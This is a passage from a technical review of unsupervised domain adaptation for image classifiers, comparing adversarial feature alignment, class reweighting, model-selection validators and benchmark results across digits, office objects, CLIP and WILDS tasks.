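Target features must then lie where there are source features, but some source features may have few target features nearby. If the positive class makes up 50% of images in the source and 90% in the target, correct features need a target-to-source ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 among the positives, so β must be at least 0.8.

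One way to implement this is to sort the source images in each batch by how much their features resemble the target's, according to the domain classifier. Training then aligns the target with only the top 1/(1 + β) of them, which is one fifth when β = 4.

Relaxing the alignment requirement allows a correct solution but doesn't rule out wrong ones, such as swapping the classes. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues need further assumptions to guarantee a correct solution. The target must consist of connected clusters, each containing images of one class and overlapping with the source. The feature extractor must be continuous and leave a gap between the source classes. Under these assumptions, the target error is zero if the relaxed alignment holds and the source error is zero.

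The proof relies on the fact that a continuous function can't split a connected cluster across a gap. Every target image is linked by small steps to a source image of the same class, and the whole chain has to stay on the same side of the gap. In the researchers' example, the source has small and medium-sized cats and dogs, the target has medium-sized and large ones, and the medium-sized animals provide the link. There may be no such link between photographs and line drawings, and the researchers note that their assumptions don't cover completely separate domains.

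The first test of the sorting method used synthetic data with these same proportions, 50% and 90%. The sorting method reached 99.9% accuracy on the target, and the source-only network reached 89.4%. DANN reached only 59.1%, close to the 60% limit that follows from the direct argument for a perfect source classifier with exact alignment. When the target classes were balanced, every adaptation method exceeded 99%, so DANN's failure came from the change in proportions.

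A test on real digits kept the source balanced and used either all ten digits or only five in the target. With five digits, exact alignment would make a perfect source classifier label half of the target images as digits absent from the target, so accuracy could not exceed 50%. The table shows the sorting method with β = 4.

| Source and target | Target digits | Source-only | DANN | Relaxed alignment |
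|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS | 0–9 | 66.7% | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| MNIST to USPS | 0–4 | 74.3% | 50.0% | 81.0% |
| MNIST to USPS | 5–9 | 59.5% | 28.2% | 60.8% |
| USPS to MNIST | 0–9 | 49.4% | 81.9% | 75.6% |
| USPS to MNIST | 0–4 | 69.4% | 57.6% | 83.5% |
| USPS to MNIST | 5–9 | 30.3% | 37.1% | 41.1% |

DANN helped considerably when all the digits were present. With half of them missing, it did worse than the source-only network in three of four tests. At least one version of relaxed alignment beat the source-only network in each of the six rows. But from MNIST to USPS with the digits 5 to 9, the six versions tested ranged from 48.7% to 67.5% accuracy, and two were well below the source-only network. A user without target labels would not know which version to choose.

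### Reweighting the classes

Tachet des Combes and colleagues keep exact alignment but change what the target is aligned with. They assume generalized label shift, under which the features within each class have the same distribution in both domains, but the class proportions may differ. Ordinary label shift makes this assumption about the images themselves. The generalized version allows drawn and photographed horses to look different as long as the network gives them similar features.

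Under this assumption, the target features match the source features once each source image has the weight

w_y = p_T(y) / p_S(y),

where y is its class. In the running example, the weights are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for positive images and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for negative ones. The domain classifier trains on the weighted source, so it no longer penalizes a correct difference in proportions.

The weights depend on the target's class proportions, which are unknown, but a method from Lipton and colleagues can estimate them from the classifier's predictions. Let C be the matrix that records how often each combination of predicted and true class occurs in the source, and let μ be the proportions of predicted classes in the target. Then

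w = C⁻¹ μ.

Suppose the classifier is right on 90% of the images in each class. If 90% of the target is positive, it will predict "positive" for 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of target images. The weights therefore satisfy

0.45 w₁ + 0.05 w₀ = 0.82

0.05 w₁ + 0.45 w₀ = 0.18,

which gives w₁ = 1.8 and w₀ = 0.2. In practice, Tachet des Combes and colleagues find the non-negative weights that fit these equations best, because inverting C can be unstable, and they update the estimate after every pass through the data.

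The formula is correct only if generalized label shift already holds, but the network needs good weights to learn features that satisfy this condition. This process is not guaranteed to reach the true weights. Suppose the network places all the positive target images among the negative source images, and all the negative target images among the positive source images. It will predict "positive" for 10% of the target and estimate weights of 0.2 for positives and 1.8 for negatives. The weighted source then matches the target exactly, even though every target prediction is wrong.

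The experiments gave better results than this worst case. They used standard datasets and also versions that kept only 30% of the source images from the first half of the classes. The table shows accuracy on the target.

| Dataset | Source-only | DANN | Estimated weights | True weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and USPS | 77.2% | 93.2% | 94.9% | 95.3% |
| MNIST and USPS, unbalanced | 75.7% | 83.2% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
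| VisDA | 48.4% | 61.9% | 63.5% | 64.2% |
| VisDA, unbalanced | 49.0% | 52.9% | 60.2% | 62.1% |
| Office-Home, unbalanced | 51.3% | 51.8% | 57.6% | 60.9% |

Unbalancing the digits lowered the source-only network's accuracy by less than 2 points but lowered DANN's by 10, and reweighting recovered most of that loss. The method also gives rare source classes more weight in the classification loss, but tests with the true weights show that reweighting the adversarial loss contributed more to the improvement. On the unbalanced digits, reweighting the adversarial loss alone raised DANN's accuracy to 94.4%, while changing the classification loss alone raised it only to 84.5%.

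Reweighting also helped CDAN, by between 2 and 6 points on the unbalanced datasets and by about 1 point or less on the original ones. Across 100 further digit tasks with different subsets of classes, the reweighted DANN beat the ordinary one every time, by an average of 6.6 points, and the gain tended to grow with the difference in class proportions. Each accuracy is the best the network reached on the target test images during training. This form of oracle selection leaves out DANN's later decline, so the advantage of reweighting might be larger if the networks were simply trained to the end.

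### A case that improves in one direction only

In tasks other than classification, the quantity to predict can differ between domains. *Towards Conditional Feature Alignment for Cross-Domain Counting* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that count the people in a photograph, using the two parts of the ShanghaiTech dataset. Crowds are much denser in Part A than in Part B. Forcing the features from both parts to have the same distribution can remove information about density, which the network needs for counting.

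The table gives the average number of people by which each network's count was off.

| Training | Part A to Part B | Part B to Part A |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 31.6 | 169.4 |
| Ordinary alignment | 43.5 | 130.7 |
| Separate alignment of people and background | 41.3 | 125.2 |
| Separate alignment by density level | 26.5 | 151.6 |
| Full method | 17.8 | 108.8 |

Ordinary alignment raised the average error by more than a third going from A to B and lowered it by almost a quarter going from B to A. But the root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes more weight, rose from 179.0 to 192.7 going from B to A.

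Aligning features only within the same density level beat no adaptation in both directions, but it was worse than ordinary alignment from B to A. The full method adds a loss that encourages the predictions for the parts of an image to add up to the prediction for the whole. It had the lowest errors, but a separate short comparison with and without that loss gave almost identical results, so the loss may not explain the gap between the last two rows.

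### When alignment has a guarantee

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text, states that adversarial alignment is appropriate when some representation preserves the label information while discarding irrelevant information about the domain. The example with two coordinates meets this condition, since x₂ is such a representation, but the network can still learn x₁ instead. A guarantee therefore needs a condition on the features that the network actually learns.

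Zhao and colleagues provide one with an upper bound that replaces λ. Let f_S(z) and f_T(z) be the probabilities that an image with features z has the label 1 in the source and in the target. Then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d(S, T) + min(average of |f_S − f_T| over the source, average of |f_S − f_T| over the target),

where d is a divergence between the feature distributions. If the features are aligned and have the same relation to the labels in both domains, the last two terms are 0 and the target error is no larger than the source error. These two conditions also imply equal class proportions. In the example with x and z, the features are aligned but the last term is 1.

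Under generalized label shift, the features within each class have the same distribution in both domains, but the class proportions may differ. A classifier then has the same error rate on each class in both domains, for example on drawn and photographed horses, so its target error can't exceed its highest error rate on any source class. If that rate is 5% and a source-only model is wrong on 30% of the target, the adapted model must be better by at least 25 points. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that matching the target to the correctly weighted source is enough to produce such features, provided that each class occupies its own region of the feature space and that this region is the same in both domains.

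A learner with one source domain can't verify these conditions, because they involve the target labels. Several source domains can provide indirect evidence. *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) looks for features whose distribution within each class is the same in all the labelled sources, and assumes that the same holds in the target. The assumption is more plausible when the sources differ widely, though requiring features to match across such sources may exclude some that would be useful in the target.

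These features can also be used to detect some failures of alignment without target labels. Suppose a classifier that uses only the stable features is wrong on at most 10% of the target images, and an aligned network disagrees with it on 50% of them. The aligned network must then be wrong on at least 40%. Wu, Chen and colleagues also align the stable features jointly with the others. In the grass example, this would expose the change in how often the class cue and the grass cue agree. For data that follow certain causal models, they prove that joint alignment makes the network less likely to rely on a feature whose relation to the labels reverses in the target.

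## Controlled comparisons of adaptation methods

In theory, alignment can help or hurt, depending on conditions that a user cannot check without target labels. Published accuracies are a poor guide to how often it helps in practice, because researchers who introduce a method often compare it with figures copied from older papers that used different networks and tuning. Several groups have therefore retrained many methods under common conditions. They also tested how well a user could choose among the trained networks without target labels, and found that this choice mattered at least as much as the choice of method.

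### Equal data and equal tuning

Musgrave and colleagues first surveyed 49 papers that leading conferences accepted between 2015 and 2021. For each pair of domains in Office-31 and Office-Home, they recorded how far each paper's best method beat the source-only network and DANN. On Office-Home, the largest average lead over DANN for any one pair rose from 4.0 percentage points in 2017 papers to 20.3 in 2021 papers. Few of the papers retrained DANN, so some of that lead may have come from better training of the newer methods.

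Their own experiment covered 19 transfers: MNIST to MNIST-M, the six pairs in Office-31 and the 12 in Office-Home. On the two office collections, every run started from the source-only network, a ResNet-50. The researchers held out 20% of each domain for testing and measured accuracy on the held-out target images. For each method and transfer, they tried 100 random combinations of settings and chose the best by the oracle method, which uses target labels. They then trained four more networks with that combination and averaged the five accuracies. They ran this search twice, applying the adaptation loss at a different layer each time, and kept the better result.

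The table gives average accuracies for some of the methods. Minimum entropy and minimum class confusion (MCC) do not use a domain classifier. Minimum entropy trains the network to make confident predictions on target images, and MCC discourages predictions that are split between classes.

| Method | MNIST to MNIST-M | Office-31 | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 57.7% | 81.3% | 62.6% |
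| ADDA | 84.9% | 76.2% | 59.7% |
| Maximum classifier discrepancy | 94.3% | 84.3% | 61.9% |
| CDAN | 88.1% | 85.3% | 66.0% |
| DANN | 93.8% | 86.7% | 65.7% |
| Minimum entropy | 56.4% | 85.8% | 66.7% |
| MCC | 63.1% | 87.9% | 69.8% |
| MCC with DANN | 94.3% | 88.7% | 69.6% |

DANN raised accuracy by 36 points on the digits, 5.4 on Office-31 and 3.1 on Office-Home. CDAN, which Long and colleagues designed as an improvement on DANN, did slightly worse than DANN on Office-31 and about the same on Office-Home. In their own paper, CDAN had beaten DANN by 6 points on Office-Home and the source-only network by almost 18. Most of that apparent benefit of adaptation depended on a weak baseline, because the source-only network reached 62.6% in the new comparison instead of 46.1%, while CDAN's accuracy was only about 2 points higher.

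The best method's lead over DANN also shrank. It was at most 7.9 points on any Office-Home pair, whereas papers from 2021 had reported gaps of up to 20.3 points.

Some methods were less accurate than the source-only network even with settings chosen by target accuracy. ADDA was worse on all six Office-31 pairs and on 11 of the 12 Office-Home pairs. Maximum classifier discrepancy was worse on seven of the Office-Home pairs, and DANN on two, by 0.2 points from Art to Real-World and by 1.0 from Clipart to Product. ADDA's result fits the earlier concern that no label constrains its target extractor, but the experiment may also have handicapped it, because Musgrave and colleagues used one optimizer, batch size and learning-rate schedule throughout, and gave all the networks within a method the same learning rate.

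DANN's gains on Office-Home also differed widely between targets, which its average doesn't show. When the target was Clipart, it gained 8.3, 6.6 and 10.5 points. On the other nine source-target pairs, the average gain was 1.3 points.

### Adding DANN to other methods

Measuring what alignment contributes to a method with several losses requires training the method with and without alignment. Musgrave and colleagues did this by adding DANN to six methods that have no domain classifier of their own, including MCC. Adding DANN raised accuracy by an average of 1.5 points on Office-31 and 1.1 on Office-Home. On Office-Home, the weakest of the six gained 3.2 points, while the two strongest lost 0.2 and 0.3. Alignment therefore added very little on these datasets to methods that already worked well without an adversary.

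On MNIST-M the result was the opposite. The six methods scored between 58% and 67% alone and between 87% and 96% with DANN. MNIST and MNIST-M have closely matching class proportions and differ systematically only in their backgrounds. These conditions are close to ideal for alignment, which probably explains the large gains. Success on MNIST-M is therefore a poor predictor of success on office objects. MCC, for example, was the best single method on both office collections but among the weaker ones on the digits.

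### Stronger networks and smaller gains

In *UDA-Bench*, Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker (2024) found another reason to distrust published comparisons. They took the released code for several adaptation methods, turned off every adaptation loss and trained on the source data alone. The networks should have been equally accurate, but their accuracies differed considerably. One codebase used a deeper classifier than the others, another augmented the source images more strongly during training, and the CDAN code averaged its predictions over ten crops of each test image. Researchers could mistake gains from any of these differences for gains from the adaptation loss.

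Kalluri and colleagues then put the methods into a single framework and tested them with five backbone networks of similar size, all pretrained on the same ImageNet images. The table shows each network's accuracy after training on the real photographs in DomainNet, without adaptation.

| Network | Real photographs | Clipart |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.9% | 44.9% |
| ResMLP | 82.7% | 46.6% |
| DeiT | 84.5% | 50.8% |
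| ConvNeXt | 84.4% | 50.8% |
| Swin | 86.0% | 55.5% |

Swin was 4 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on photographs but almost 11 points more accurate on clipart. Without adaptation, Swin also beat the best adapted ResNet-50 (54.5%), so replacing the network improved accuracy slightly more than several years of work on adaptation methods.

Adaptation still helped the newer networks, but by less. Relative to source-only training, the best method raised accuracy on clipart by 20% with ResNet-50, 10% with DeiT and 7% with Swin. The gain was about 9 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 4 for Swin. Having fewer errors to correct explains only part of this decline, since adaptation also removed a smaller share of the errors, about 16% for ResNet-50 and 9% for Swin. The pattern was similar on Office-Home, where the best relative gain from Art to Product fell from 18% to 8%.

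The experiment may exaggerate the trend because the researchers saved computing time by keeping the default settings from each method's original paper, and most of those papers had used ResNet-50. These settings may suit Swin less well, and searching for new ones could recover some of the lost gain. Neither study shows how much a well-tuned adversarial loss adds to a modern network, since Kalluri and colleagues did not tune the settings for their five networks and Musgrave and colleagues did a thorough search on only one network.

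The ranking of methods also depended on the network. CDAN, an adversarial method from 2017, performed best on clipart with Swin, ConvNeXt and DeiT. It beat PMTrans, a newer method designed for transformers, when both used DeiT. Part of the newer methods' lead over adversarial alignment therefore came from the networks they used.

With a quarter of the unlabelled target images, every method came within about 1 point of the accuracy it reached with all of them. In contrast, using all the labelled source images instead of half raised target accuracy by up to 10%. Kalluri and colleagues suggest that the domain classifier limits adversarial methods, because its accuracy also stopped rising after about a quarter of the target images. These results are compatible with the theory of Ben-David and colleagues, although Kalluri and colleagues see a conflict. The theory's upper bound on error becomes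 tighter as unlabelled data accumulate, but the bound can fall while the error stays the same.

The pretraining images also mattered. To test transfer from bird photographs to bird drawings, the researchers pretrained ResNet-50 on a million images from either ImageNet or iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. Source-only accuracy was 50.2% with ImageNet and 58.8% with iNaturalist, even though the researchers had removed its images of every species in the bird dataset. The best adaptation method reached 62.9% with ImageNet and 67.5% with iNaturalist, so its gain over the source-only network fell from about 13 points to 9 when the features were better suited to the task.

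### CLIP and DINO

CLIP can classify images "zero-shot", using only the class names, without training on the source or target images. The survey *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that zero-shot CLIP averages 71.8% on Office-Home with a ResNet-50 and 82.4% with a transformer. The best method in the comparison by Musgrave and colleagues reached 69.8%, even though it had trained on Office-Home's labelled source images and unlabelled target images.

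Adaptation without an adversary can improve on this. The same survey lists a method that raises the ResNet-50 version from 71.8% to 81.1% using unlabelled target images and a source-trained network, but no source images. In *Source-Free Domain Adaptation with Vision-Language Prior* (2026), another method of this type outperformed CLIP on every group of transfers. Averaging the predictions of CLIP and a source-trained network also helped on most datasets, by up to 7.2%, so the source labels held information that CLIP lacked. Most current methods make little use of this information. *Generalizing vision-language models to novel domains* points out that adapted versions of CLIP reach similar accuracies on a given target whichever source they use, because they rely heavily on CLIP's own predicted labels.

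The most direct test of adversarial alignment is by Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, with no target images in training, and tested it on 33 other datasets. Adding an adversarial domain loss to the image encoder gave worse results than ordinary fine-tuning. They argue that CLIP has learned useful features from many domains, and that forcing the encoder to hide the domain makes it forget some of them. Their own method trains CLIP to recognize an image's style and separates that information from the class only at the final layer. It outperformed existing fine-tuning methods on the datasets least like ImageNet and did about as well as them on the others.

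The same paper shows how destructive the adversarial loss can be, because the researchers also used gradient reversal to erase knowledge. They wanted a version of CLIP with no exposure to images like those in DomainNet, but retraining CLIP without such images would have cost too much. Instead, they trained a domain classifier to distinguish DomainNet images from random noise and reversed its gradient, while continuing to train CLIP on ordinary captioned photographs. Compared with the same training without the adversary, accuracy fell from 67.0% to 53.0% on clipart, from 57.2% to 45.5% on sketches and from 80.7% to 73.3% on real photographs. Average accuracy on the 33 other datasets fell by 4 points. Aligning images with noise is much more extreme than aligning drawings with photographs, since noise has no classes to preserve, but the result shows that the gradient can remove class information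 from a strong network even when another loss favors keeping it.

Ordinary fine-tuning also has drawbacks. The less a dataset resembled ImageNet, the worse CLIP did on it after fine-tuning (correlation −0.76). Son and colleagues also warn that CLIP's training images probably included many like those in the standard benchmarks, so its zero-shot accuracy on Office-Home may overstate how well it would do on unfamiliar kinds of images.

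For the DINO networks, the evidence is less direct. In *Towards Robust Deep Learning-based Rumex Obtusifolius Detection from Drone Images*, Schrag, Turkoglu and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to find a common weed in pictures taken by a ground robot on Danish farms, then tested them on drone pictures of Swiss meadows. ResNets transferred poorly, but improved substantially when the researchers combined matching the means and covariances of the features with classifier discrepancy. DINOv2 and DINOv3, fine-tuned only on the robot's pictures, did better still. The best DINOv3 network had a median F1 score of 0.81 across the drone flights, where 1 is perfect. The researchers selected each network by its score on held-out robot pictures, so a user without labeled drone pictures could have obtained the same result.

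Schrag and colleagues showed that using a better network can help more than adapting an older one, but they did not apply alignment to the DINO networks. The decline in gains that Kalluri and colleagues observed seems to have continued with CLIP, where the adversarial loss lowered accuracy. It is still unknown whether alignment would improve DINOv2 or DINOv3.

Large-scale pretraining has not removed domain information from the features. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten networks pretrained on microscope images of tissue. Their features predicted the hospital more accurately than the type of cancer, and cancer classification errors tended to involve images of other classes from the same hospital. Alignment can target this hospital information. *AdvDINO* (2025) builds gradient reversal into DINO-style pretraining instead of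 adding it afterwards.

*Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) tested a simpler correction, ComBat, on six pathology networks. ComBat is a standard procedure that removes differences between hospitals in the average and spread of each feature. A score combining accuracy and robustness fell in 34 of 48 combinations of network, classifier and dataset and rose in 14, with an average change of −0.63 points. ComBat is not adversarial, but these results raise the same concern that removing traces of the hospital also removes information about the disease.

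### Choosing a model without target labels

All these methods have settings that the user must choose, including the strength of the adversarial loss and the number of training steps. Without target labels, the user has to choose them with a validator.

The survey by Musgrave and colleagues found that researchers rarely work under this restriction. Of the 49 papers, 35 had official code, and the code for 33 of these used target labels to choose among models. Only 11 of the 35 papers described their selection method, and only two of those descriptions matched the code. Six papers reported using reverse validation or one of two forms of importance weighting, but the code for five of them used target labels and the code for the sixth used the confidence of the predictions.

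Reverse validation trains a second model in the opposite direction:

1. Adapt a model from the labelled source to the unlabelled target in the usual way.
2. Label the target images with its predictions.
3. Adapt a second model from the target, with these predicted labels, to the source images, with their labels hidden.
4. Measure the second model's accuracy on the true source labels.

If the first model labelled the target badly, the second should learn badly and score low. Training a second model doubles the training time, and the check can miss the errors that alignment tends to cause. Suppose the first model aligns drawn horses with photographed dogs, and drawn dogs with photographed horses, so it mislabels every drawing. The second model then learns to call drawn horses "dog". If it also aligns them with photographed dogs, it labels those photographs correctly, and the same happens with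 the photographed horses. The first model therefore gets a perfect score despite 0% accuracy on the target.

Importance-weighted validation uses held-out source images but gives more weight to those that resemble the target. Each image's loss is multiplied by

w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x),

which a domain classifier can estimate as q/(1 − q) when it trains on equal numbers of images from each domain. In the earlier example of photographs and drawings, weighting photographs by 1/9 and drawings by 9 turns the source accuracy of 91.5% into an estimate of 63.5%, which is exactly the target accuracy.

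Like weighted training, this estimate assumes covariate shift and requires the source to contain some drawings. If the weights are computed from aligned features, the domain classifier may be unable to tell the domains apart. In that case q is about 0.5 everywhere, every weight is about 1, and the score is about equal to the ordinary source loss. Deep embedded validation (DEV), a later version, adds a correction to reduce noise in the estimate. The correction divides by the variance of the weights, so the score can become enormous when the weights are nearly equal.

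Information maximisation looks only at the model's predictions on the target. If p is the vector of class probabilities for an image and H is entropy, the score is

H(average of p over the target) − average of H(p) over the target.

The first term is large when the predictions are spread evenly over the classes, and the second is small when each prediction is confident. With two classes, a model that confidently labels half the images as horses and half as dogs scores ln 2, or 0.69. A model that labels every image as a horse scores 0, and so does one that gives both classes equal probability for every image.

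The formula doesn't depend on whether the predictions are right, so a confident model with the two classes swapped also scores 0.69. A worse model can even score higher than a better one. If 90% of the target images are horses, a model that labels every image correctly and confidently scores only 0.33, less than a confident model that mislabels half of the horses as dogs.

*Tune it the Right Way* (Saito, Kim and colleagues, 2021) showed this kind of failure with DANN. The synthetic target contained only one of the source's two classes. DANN spread the target points over both classes and was very confident about its mistakes, so a validator based on confidence ranked it above an unadapted network that classified the points better. The paper proposed soft neighbourhood density, which gives higher scores to features that place each target image close to many others. In the paper's experiments,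 it came close to the best possible choice in 80% of cases.

### How much accuracy validators lose

Soft neighbourhood density did much worse in the larger experiment by Musgrave and colleagues, who computed validators for 1.36 million saved versions of their networks across 11 transfers. On all six Office-31 pairs, the version with the highest density classified 3.2% of target images correctly. With 31 classes, a network would get the same score by giving every image the same label. Such a network puts all the target images in one dense cluster, which gives it the best possible density score. Saito, Kim and colleagues had noted this weakness and advised checking that a model is accurate on the source, but that check did not exclude the collapsed networks in Musgrave's experiment. Their own tests compared fewer networks, with only five adversarial strengths for CDAN, so there were fewer chances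 of selecting a collapsed one.

The other validators avoided total collapse once the researchers discarded networks with low source accuracy, but they were still far from the oracle. When used to choose among all methods and settings, information maximisation fell an average of 13.9 points short of the oracle across the 11 transfers, and DEV fell 14.8 points short. On Office-31, the networks chosen by information maximisation averaged about 78%, while the source-only network had scored 81.3% on a different set of target images. A user relying on this validator would probably have done as well without any adaptation.

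A user who had already chosen DANN and needed only its settings would have lost 9.3 points by choosing them with information maximisation and 5.5 by using DEV. With settings chosen using target labels, DANN beat the source-only network by only 5.4 points on Office-31 and 3.1 on Office-Home.

A follow-up, *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022), ranked validators on a million saved networks from ten methods and 31 transfers. Source accuracy was the best validator on average for six of the ten methods. It was also the best on Office-31 and Office-Home, but it did poorly on the digits and on DomainNet. The three best pairings of a method with a validator all used a new score, which clusters the target features and checks how well the clusters agree with the predicted classes.

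In *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023) compared 15 validators on 21 transfers, including two from VisDA. They split the target images into adaptation, validation and test sets. The table shows the average test accuracy of the networks selected using some of the validators. The V-measure, another score for how well clusters agree with predictions, had the best average rank.

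| How the network was chosen | Source-only | DANN | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target labels (oracle) | 65.6% | 68.3% | 72.4% |
| V-measure | 48.0% | 64.6% | 69.7% |
| Source accuracy | 63.5% | 62.4% | 69.1% |
| Information maximisation | 49.3% | 62.8% | 66.8% |
| Soft neighbourhood density | 32.5% | 46.5% | 35.1% |

A source-only network chosen by source accuracy, which is the natural baseline for a user, scored 63.5%. DANN beat this baseline by about 1 point when its networks were chosen by the V-measure, but fell about 1 point short when they were chosen by source accuracy. Only three of the 15 validators chose DANN networks that beat the baseline on average. MCC kept most of its advantage, leading by 5 to 6 points even when its networks were chosen by source accuracy. The methods differed partly in how many good networks they produced, as only 24.9% of the saved DANN networks beat the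 source-only baseline, compared with 43.4% for MCC.

The V-measure's result is also slightly optimistic, because the researchers needed target labels to identify it as the best of the 15. The experiment tried only ten combinations of settings per method. A longer search might have raised the oracle's accuracy, but it is unclear whether any validator would have found the better networks.

Even when the unadapted network is among the candidates, a validator can still select a less accurate one. Ericsson and colleagues included unadapted networks as candidates when they tested methods that adapt without source images on Office-Home. For one method, a confidence-based validator selected networks with an average accuracy of 4.8%, although an unadapted candidate had 56.5%.

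Some researchers train for a fixed number of steps and report the final network instead of choosing a checkpoint. Büyükbaş, Aptoula and colleagues (2026) did this in *Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Multi-Label Image Classification*, which covers images that can have several labels. Two of the four existing methods they extended to this problem failed to improve on the unadapted network, and on two of five transfers none of the four improved on it. These methods were not adversarial, but the results show that a fixed schedule does not protect against harmful adaptation.

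### Selection by agreement in medical imaging

In *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (July 2026), Xiong, Gallée and colleagues tried to combine the validators instead of looking for the best one. They considered seven transfers between datasets from different hospitals or research projects. Five involved brain scans of people with and without Alzheimer's disease, and two involved chest X-rays with and without pneumonia. To produce the candidates, they ran ten methods, including DANN and CDAN, at three adaptation strengths each and saved 50 versions per run.

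Their procedure has three steps:

1. Within each method, every validator nominates the saved network it scores highest.
2. For each target image, average the class probabilities from all the nominated networks and take the most probable class as a reference label.
3. Choose the single network, out of all the candidates, whose predictions agree best with these reference labels.

Because networks are nominated within each method, a validator cannot fill the reference with networks trained on a loss like its own. Information maximisation, for example, would otherwise tend to favour methods that maximise something similar.

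The oracle reached an average accuracy of 90.8%, with each class weighted equally. The best individual validator, a more stable version of DEV, reached 81.5%, and plain source accuracy reached 80.7%. The agreement method reached 84.5%, closing about a third of the gap between the best validator and the oracle, and beat every individual validator on five of the seven transfers.

The remaining gap of about 6 points may be overstated. The researchers measured the oracle's accuracy on the same images they used to choose its network, and picking the highest of more than a thousand noisy scores favours networks that scored well by chance. One brain-scan dataset has only 85 patients with Alzheimer's disease, or 17 in each of the five test groups, so a single patient changes the accuracy by about 3 points. On the chest X-rays, where the test sets contained thousands of images, the gap was 5 points.

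The main comparison doesn't include a source-only network, so it shows that agreement is a better way to choose among adapted networks but not that the chosen network is better than an unadapted one. Choosing by agreement also depends on the candidates making different mistakes. If the target has far fewer sick patients than the source, every method that matches the overall distributions is pushed toward labeling healthy patients as sick. A reference built mostly from such networks would contain the same error, and networks that share it would score higher.

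### Shifts unlike the benchmarks

These experiments make methods comparable on a few well-known collections, but rankings often changed from one collection to another. MCC led on office objects and did poorly on digits. Source accuracy was the best validator on Office-Home and a poor one on DomainNet. To apply these results to a new kind of image, a user would need to know which benchmark it resembles, including in how the labels relate to the images. Unlabelled data do not show this relationship. The benchmarks are also less varied than the number of transfers suggests. Office-Home's 12 pairs come from only four domains, so a peculiarity of Clipart affects six of the pairs.

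Kalluri and colleagues found that adaptation methods that improve accuracy on some domain shifts can reduce it on others. Using a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, they tested four methods from photographs to clipart, from photographs of birds to drawings, and from pictures of places in the United States to places in Asia. All four beat the source-only network on clipart and birds. On places, they scored between 26.9% and 33.0%, compared with 34.6% for the source-only network. Pretraining on a collection of scenes raised every score, but all four methods were still worse than no adaptation. The researchers kept the default settings, and a search might have found settings that did not reduce accuracy, but someone relying on the clipart and bird results would have had no warning that the methods could do worse than no adaptation on places.

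A few target labels would give that warning. With 100 randomly chosen labelled images, the standard error of an accuracy near 65% is about 5 points. That is precise enough to expose a collapsed network, but not to detect a gain of 1 or 2 points from alignment. Musgrave and colleagues object that anyone with such labels should train on them, which makes the problem semi-supervised. They also argue that an inconsistent validator can waste time and money better spent on labelling.

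## Tests on shifts from hospitals, satellites and wildlife cameras

Most adaptation benchmarks pair domains that look obviously different, such as photographs and clipart. The WILDS collection instead contains shifts that arise in actual use. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, added unlabelled data to eight of its ten datasets and compared DANN and other methods with source-only training. Three of the eight tasks are image classification:

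- Tumours. The network receives a small patch from a microscope slide of a lymph node and decides whether it contains tumour tissue. The score is accuracy on a test set that is half tumour and half normal tissue.
- Satellite images. The network chooses among 62 types of building or land use. The score is accuracy in whichever of five world regions it does worst.
- Wildlife cameras. The network chooses among 182 classes of animal. The score is macro-F1, here multiplied by 100.

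| Task | Labelled source images | Unlabelled images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours | 302,436 from three hospitals | 600,030 from the target hospital | 85,054 from the target hospital |
| Satellite images | 76,863 from 2002–2013 | 173,208 from 2016–2018 | 22,108 from 2016–2018 |
| Wildlife cameras | 129,809 from 243 cameras | 819,120 from 3,215 other cameras | 42,791 from 48 new cameras |

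The comparison included one other alignment method, CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of the features without an adversary. It also included three self-training methods, which use the network's own predictions as labels for the unlabelled images. Pseudo-Label and FixMatch update those labels with every batch. Noisy Student finishes training one network, uses it to label the images, then trains a second network with those labels. The last method, SwAV, pretrains the network on the unlabelled images before training it on the labelled source images.

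All the methods in the next table except the first used data augmentation, or training on randomly altered copies of the images. The alterations included rotating the image, changing its colour and contrast, and blanking out part of it.

| Training | Tumours | Satellite images | Wildlife cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only, no augmentation | 70.8 | 33.7 | 30.6 |
| Source-only | 82.0 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
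| DANN | 68.4 | 34.6 | 31.9 |
| CORAL | 77.9 | 34.1 | 27.9 |
| Pseudo-Label | 67.7 | 33.7 | 30.3 |
| FixMatch | 71.0 | 32.1 | 31.0 |
| Noisy Student | 86.7 | 37.8 | 32.1 |
| SwAV pretraining | 91.4 | 36.3 | 29.0 |

On the tumour task, DANN scored almost 14 points below source-only training with the same augmentation, and slightly below source-only training without augmentation. The size of the gap is uncertain because the standard deviation between runs was 7.4 points for source-only training and 9.2 for DANN. On the other two tasks, DANN scored 0.2 and 0.3 points lower, well within the variation between runs.

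Augmentation alone raised tumour accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0%, probably because the random colour changes resemble the differences between hospitals' stains.

A faulty implementation of DANN probably doesn't explain the poor results. When Sagawa and colleagues tested their implementation on DomainNet, training on photographs and adapting to sketches, it reached 39.4% accuracy, compared with 35.9% for source-only training. An earlier study had reported 40.0% for DANN on the same pair. However, besides involving a different type of shift from the tumour experiment, the DomainNet test used target labels to choose settings. Its network was also pretrained on ImageNet, whereas the tumour network started from random weights.

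A fourth task also uses satellite images, but the network predicts the wealth of African villages instead of a class. DANN did considerably worse than source-only training, with a correlation between predicted and true wealth of 0.33 instead of 0.49. Both figures are the lower of the correlations for urban and rural areas. Countries differ in wealth, so matching features across them may remove information the network needs, as it did in crowd counting.

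### Why DANN did badly on tumours

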